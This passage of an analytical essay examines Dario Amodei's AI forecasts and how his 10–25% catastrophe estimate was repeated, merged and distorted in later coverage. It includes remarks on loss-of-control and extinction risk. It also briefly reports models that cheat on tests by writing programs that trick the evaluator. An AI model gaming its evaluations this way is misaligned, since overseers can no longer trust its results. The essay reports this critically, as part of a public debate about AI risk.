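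Other forecasts are not yet due. In early 2026 Amodei gave a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. For programming, where a computer can often check the result, he expected models to handle the whole job in one or two years.

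Some forecasts are too vague to score. In 2023, Amodei suspected that AI would pass all the thresholds he had listed for Patel "within a few years", and he thought models were "just on the cusp" of connecting biological facts into discoveries. In September 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reported that Amodei and Coxon both thought something terrifying could happen within months. It includes a prediction of "quite scary" capabilities in six months to a year, which nobody can check without knowing what counts as scary.

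### Spending and economic effects

Amodei's forecasts of training costs include dates and amounts, but they are hard to check because developers seldom publish the figures, and a model's cost can mean the final training run alone or include the experiments that led up to it. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This shows that a company could build one of the strongest models that year for much less than a billion dollars, though it does not refute the forecast, which was about the most expensive models. Amodei also knew of at least one plan to spend that much when he made the forecast, so it was not purely an extrapolation. In its April 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic had already envisaged spending a billion dollars within eighteen months.

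He was more cautious about economic effects and gave no dates for them. He told Patel in 2023 that a model better than the average person at every task might still add little to AI research, where it would have to speed up the work of the thousand best experts. He also said businesses would need time to fit AI into their work. He thought the models were already smart enough for many businesses to use chatbots far more efficiently than they did, but that working out how took time.

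Patel challenged this explanation in 2026, calling diffusion (the gradual spread of a technology through the economy) "cope" for what the models could not do. He argued that an AI can read a company's files in minutes, and that the company can copy one that works well, so an AI should be easier to bring in than a new employee, and companies hire people all the time. Amodei answered that large firms were adopting Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but still had to get it past their lawyers and security staff. He also pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025.

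Revenue measures what customers pay, but Patel had asked what they were producing, and he saw no flood of new software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang later found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* This gap fits Amodei's expectation of friction. It also fits Patel's suspicion that the models lack something the work requires, because the gap alone doesn't show its cause. Since Amodei never said how large the friction would be or how long it would last, almost any delay would have confirmed his forecast.

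### The warning about biological weapons

Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony, which he and Bartlett also discussed, included a warning that is easier to check. He said that within two to three years, or by July 2025 to July 2026, AI might supply all the missing steps in making a biological weapon. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him as saying that this would let "many more actors" carry out large-scale attacks.

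Amodei explained the evidence to Patel the week after the hearing. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for about six months, studying the whole process an attacker would follow. The missing steps often required practical laboratory knowledge, such as recognising from a failed experiment that the temperature was too low. The models of 2023 supplied such steps only occasionally and sometimes made things up, and Amodei said this unreliability kept people safe. Because earlier models had done worse, he expected the improvement to continue. He was not certain that the danger would arise, saying, "It could be 50-50."

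Patel raised the awkward precedent of GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first withheld in 2019, when Amodei worked there, for fear of misuse. The fear soon looked laughable. Amodei replied that OpenAI had announced the decision as an experiment, meant to establish a habit of caution while nobody knew what was dangerous. He said that by 2023 he had far more evidence, having watched many abilities emerge from faint beginnings. That is a fair reply, but it means the warning depends on the quality of the biological evidence.

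In May 2025, two months before the period began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards required by ASL-3, a level in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, as it had done for earlier models, though it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. In 2024, Amodei had told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would not be surprised if Anthropic reached ASL-3 the following year.

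Later evidence partly supports the warning. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models may already have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. City AM's *How seriously should we take Anthropic founder’s ‘civilisational threat’ essay?* quotes his concern that models "are approaching (or may already have reached)" the knowledge needed to create and release such weapons. In 2023 he warned of AI that could supply every missing step, and halfway through the period he was still unsure whether such AI existed.

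The warning has held up better than the GPT-2 precedent would suggest. It was about what models would make possible, so the lack of a publicly known attack does not refute it, particularly as developers have since added safeguards. The main reason for doubt is that much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the forecast and ran the tests. A model that helps someone in a test may also help less in a real laboratory, where they must carry out every step by hand.

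## How the estimate was repeated and revised after 2023

Events have tested many of Amodei's forecasts about AI's abilities, but nothing since 2023 can show whether 10–25% was the right estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Over the next three years, other people repeated the figures with little change, though the event the figures referred to changed a great deal.

### From "catastrophically wrong" to p(doom)

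Within a day, on 7 October 2023, the podcaster Liron Shapira restated the estimate on X, formerly Twitter, as "Dario Amodei's P(doom) is 10–25%". His post kept the range but replaced Amodei's reference to a catastrophe on the scale of civilization with "P(doom)", which readers can interpret differently.

Ten days later, the newsletter Newcomer quoted Amodei's words and both figures, but in a piece focused on killer machines. The piece introduced a podcast episode called "AI Kills Us All", whose guest had written *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*. Eric Newcomer described the likelier, more boring future as one in which AI doesn't secretly try to destroy us as we sleep. That description leaves out misuse and conflict between states, both of which Amodei had named.

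On December 6, Kevin Roose of The New York Times published an article about p(doom) headlined "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". People normally measure a metric in the same way, but they had never done so with p(doom). Lists that rank people by their p(doom) nevertheless treat it as a single quantity.

PauseAI, a campaign group, keeps a *List of p(doom) values* that is more careful than most. It defines p(doom) as the probability of very bad outcomes, with extinction only as an example, and it counts a plague that kills a large part of the population or a cyberattack that causes social collapse. This is close to what Amodei described. PauseAI also warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon, but it still ranks everyone on one scale, alongside a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumping. Amodei comes just above one pull of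 the trigger in Russian roulette, a 16.7% risk, so PauseAI probably ranked him by the midpoint of his range, 17.5%. Because all these comparisons are chances of dying, readers could easily take Amodei's number for one too.

A note on the same list cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12% but the existential risk from AI at only 3%. Nobody knows whether Amodei would divide his estimate in the same proportion, but if he did, the resulting error would be about fourfold, since his 10–25% would correspond to an existential risk of about 2.5–6%.

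In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* presented the estimate as a probability of extinction. It defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, gave Amodei's as 10–25%, and wrote that AI's makers saw a "1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance it wipes away our species". It asked readers whether they would board a plane at those odds. NewsBusters had already replaced catastrophe with extinction within weeks of the 2023 interview, so the meaning did not shift gradually from one to the other.

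Both accurate and inaccurate accounts of the estimate circulated, and its origin became harder to trace. *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction* (Crouse, 2025), published a day after the Axios column, credited the 10–25% figure to an interview with Shapira. The error probably came from Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates, which at the time cited Shapira's post as the source for the figure.

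### The 25% answer at the Axios summit

On 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom) on stage at a summit in Washington. After saying how much he disliked the term, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and, as Axios reported, a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

In the conversation, Amodei repeated his warning that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs. According to Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025), he called this uncertain but "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic had to speak up, and suggested taxing AI companies to support people who lose their jobs. In that day's newsletter, Axios (2025) also reported his view that allowing chip exports to China might prove "the single most disastrous national security decision" of President Trump's term. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*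 lists, among the dangers discussed, models that cheat on tests by writing programs that trick the evaluator. When VandeHei asked whether Anthropic feared creating a monster, co-founder Jack Clark said, "We worry a lot about that."

No published quotation ties these dangers to the 25%, but Windows Central's headline presented the figure as a chance that AI "could threaten job losses and security risks". That fits poorly with what Amodei wrote four months later, when he said he would bet "pretty strongly" against the labour market adjusting to AI roughly as it had to earlier technologies. If severe job disruption were enough to count as things going really badly, 25% would have been too low for him. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described a "society-ending disaster", which is closer to the 2023 estimate but isn't Amodei's phrase either.

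It is hard to tell whether he had revised the estimate. Someone who still found 10% as believable as 25% would more naturally have answered 15% or 20%, so the reply is some evidence that he had moved towards the top of his range. But he did not say he had changed his mind, and he may have repeated the number people remembered. Axios wrote that he had given the 25% figure before, but it did not mention the 10%.

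The looser wording could also explain a higher number, because more futures count as going "really, really badly" than as catastrophes for civilization. VandeHei's question, however, would suggest a lower number, because Axios explains p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is narrower than what Amodei described in 2023. Most likely, Amodei roughly restated his old estimate and leaned towards its upper end.

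In the July interview with Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he gave a similar number, "maybe 20 or 25%", for the chance that models would stop improving within two years, perhaps for lack of data or computing power. He said his warnings would then look silly. Such a stall is close to the opposite of a catastrophe, since it would at least postpone the dangers of more powerful models.

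The July remark does help interpret the September one. His two September figures added up to 100%, as in 2023, and left no room for a future in which AI stalls, so he was probably assuming that progress would continue or would resume after a pause. If a stall had a 20–25% chance and was permanent and harmless, the overall risk of things going really badly would be 0.25 × 0.75 to 0.25 × 0.80, or about 19–20%.

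### How the two estimates merged

Wikipedia's table now lists Amodei at 10–25%, dates this to 17 September 2025 and cites the Axios report from the summit. The range comes from the 2023 interview, but the date and citation are for his 2025 answer of 25%. The Axios report doesn't include the 10% figure, and the date makes it look as if Amodei repeated the whole range in 2025. The report replaced a citation to Shapira's post, and the entry no longer connects the range to the interview.

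Axios published both versions on 9 September 2026. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' explainer on how AI could kill everyone reports that he estimated a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Each article reports one statement fairly but doesn't mention the other, and both put his number beside estimates of the risk of extinction.

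### Amodei's statements in 2026

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives no numerical probability of catastrophe or of misalignment. He writes that people can overcome the risks if they act decisively and carefully, and that "our odds are good". He rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but calls it a real risk with "a measurable probability of happening".

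These remarks are compatible with 25% and with much lower figures. The essay suggests why he might have left out a number. He warns against "doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and he says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He does write that the world is "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but this concerns how soon the danger may come and need not mean that catastrophe has become more likely.

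His tone was sharper by September, when he said "For too long the industry lied" about AI's risks and "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He doesn't seem to have given a newer estimate. Wikipedia's editors added other people's figures as late as October 2026 but listed none from Amodei dated after the 2025 summit.

### Evan Hubinger's statement and the charge of marketing

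In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Some of the press had long attributed a similar estimate to Amodei. Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning and accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

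Hubinger's estimate is more definite than Amodei's because it is for extinction within a stated time span. Extinction is one kind of civilization-scale catastrophe, so Hubinger must also put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10%. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but the men would disagree if Amodei had mostly survivable disasters in mind.

Journalists also changed Hubinger's wording. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves out his time frame of a decade. In an interview broadcast by Twin Cities PBS, a journalist paraphrased the estimate as what "we think", which made one researcher's figure sound like the company's.

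Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, although its message was not new, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Axios suggests that AI researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears it as a safety alarm.

Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from its initial public offering, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. The marketing charge was already familiar. In June 2025, Crouse had reported its simplest form, that a product seems more powerful if customers believe it might destroy the world.

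Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, makes the subtler argument that Anthropic's work on catastrophic risk also made its models more reliable and controllable, which businesses will pay for. He therefore calls the January essay as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, and notes how often Amodei mentions the constitution, the document of principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. He does not think Amodei is insincere. This version of the charge is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to lie, but for the same reason it isn't evidence that the danger is exaggerated.

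Amodei had answered his critics in August. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he complained that social media clips make him sound gloomier than his essays do. He argued that honesty about risk is right "on the merits" and no worse for public trust than avoiding the subject. Ma also observes that Amodei had toned down his warning about jobs as Anthropic approached its share sale. He would have had little reason to do that if fear were simply good for business. However, a company might gain from seeming powerful and still lose from seeming to threaten its customers' jobs.

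The best reply to the charge is that people with nothing to sell give the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has put the risk of extinction at 10–20%. Coxon attacked the company whose product he was said to be advertising. By June 2025, Axios had counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. In 2017, four years before he had a company to promote, Amodei said that he could not rule out AGI destroying humanity.

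Paul Christiano is a less independent source, because he warned about AI while announcing that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, but now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Campaigners also have interests, and PauseAI ends its list with an appeal to join.

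Even so, the range of people who share the concern makes it hard to believe that AI companies invented it to sell their products. Their agreement is much weaker evidence for any particular percentage. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".
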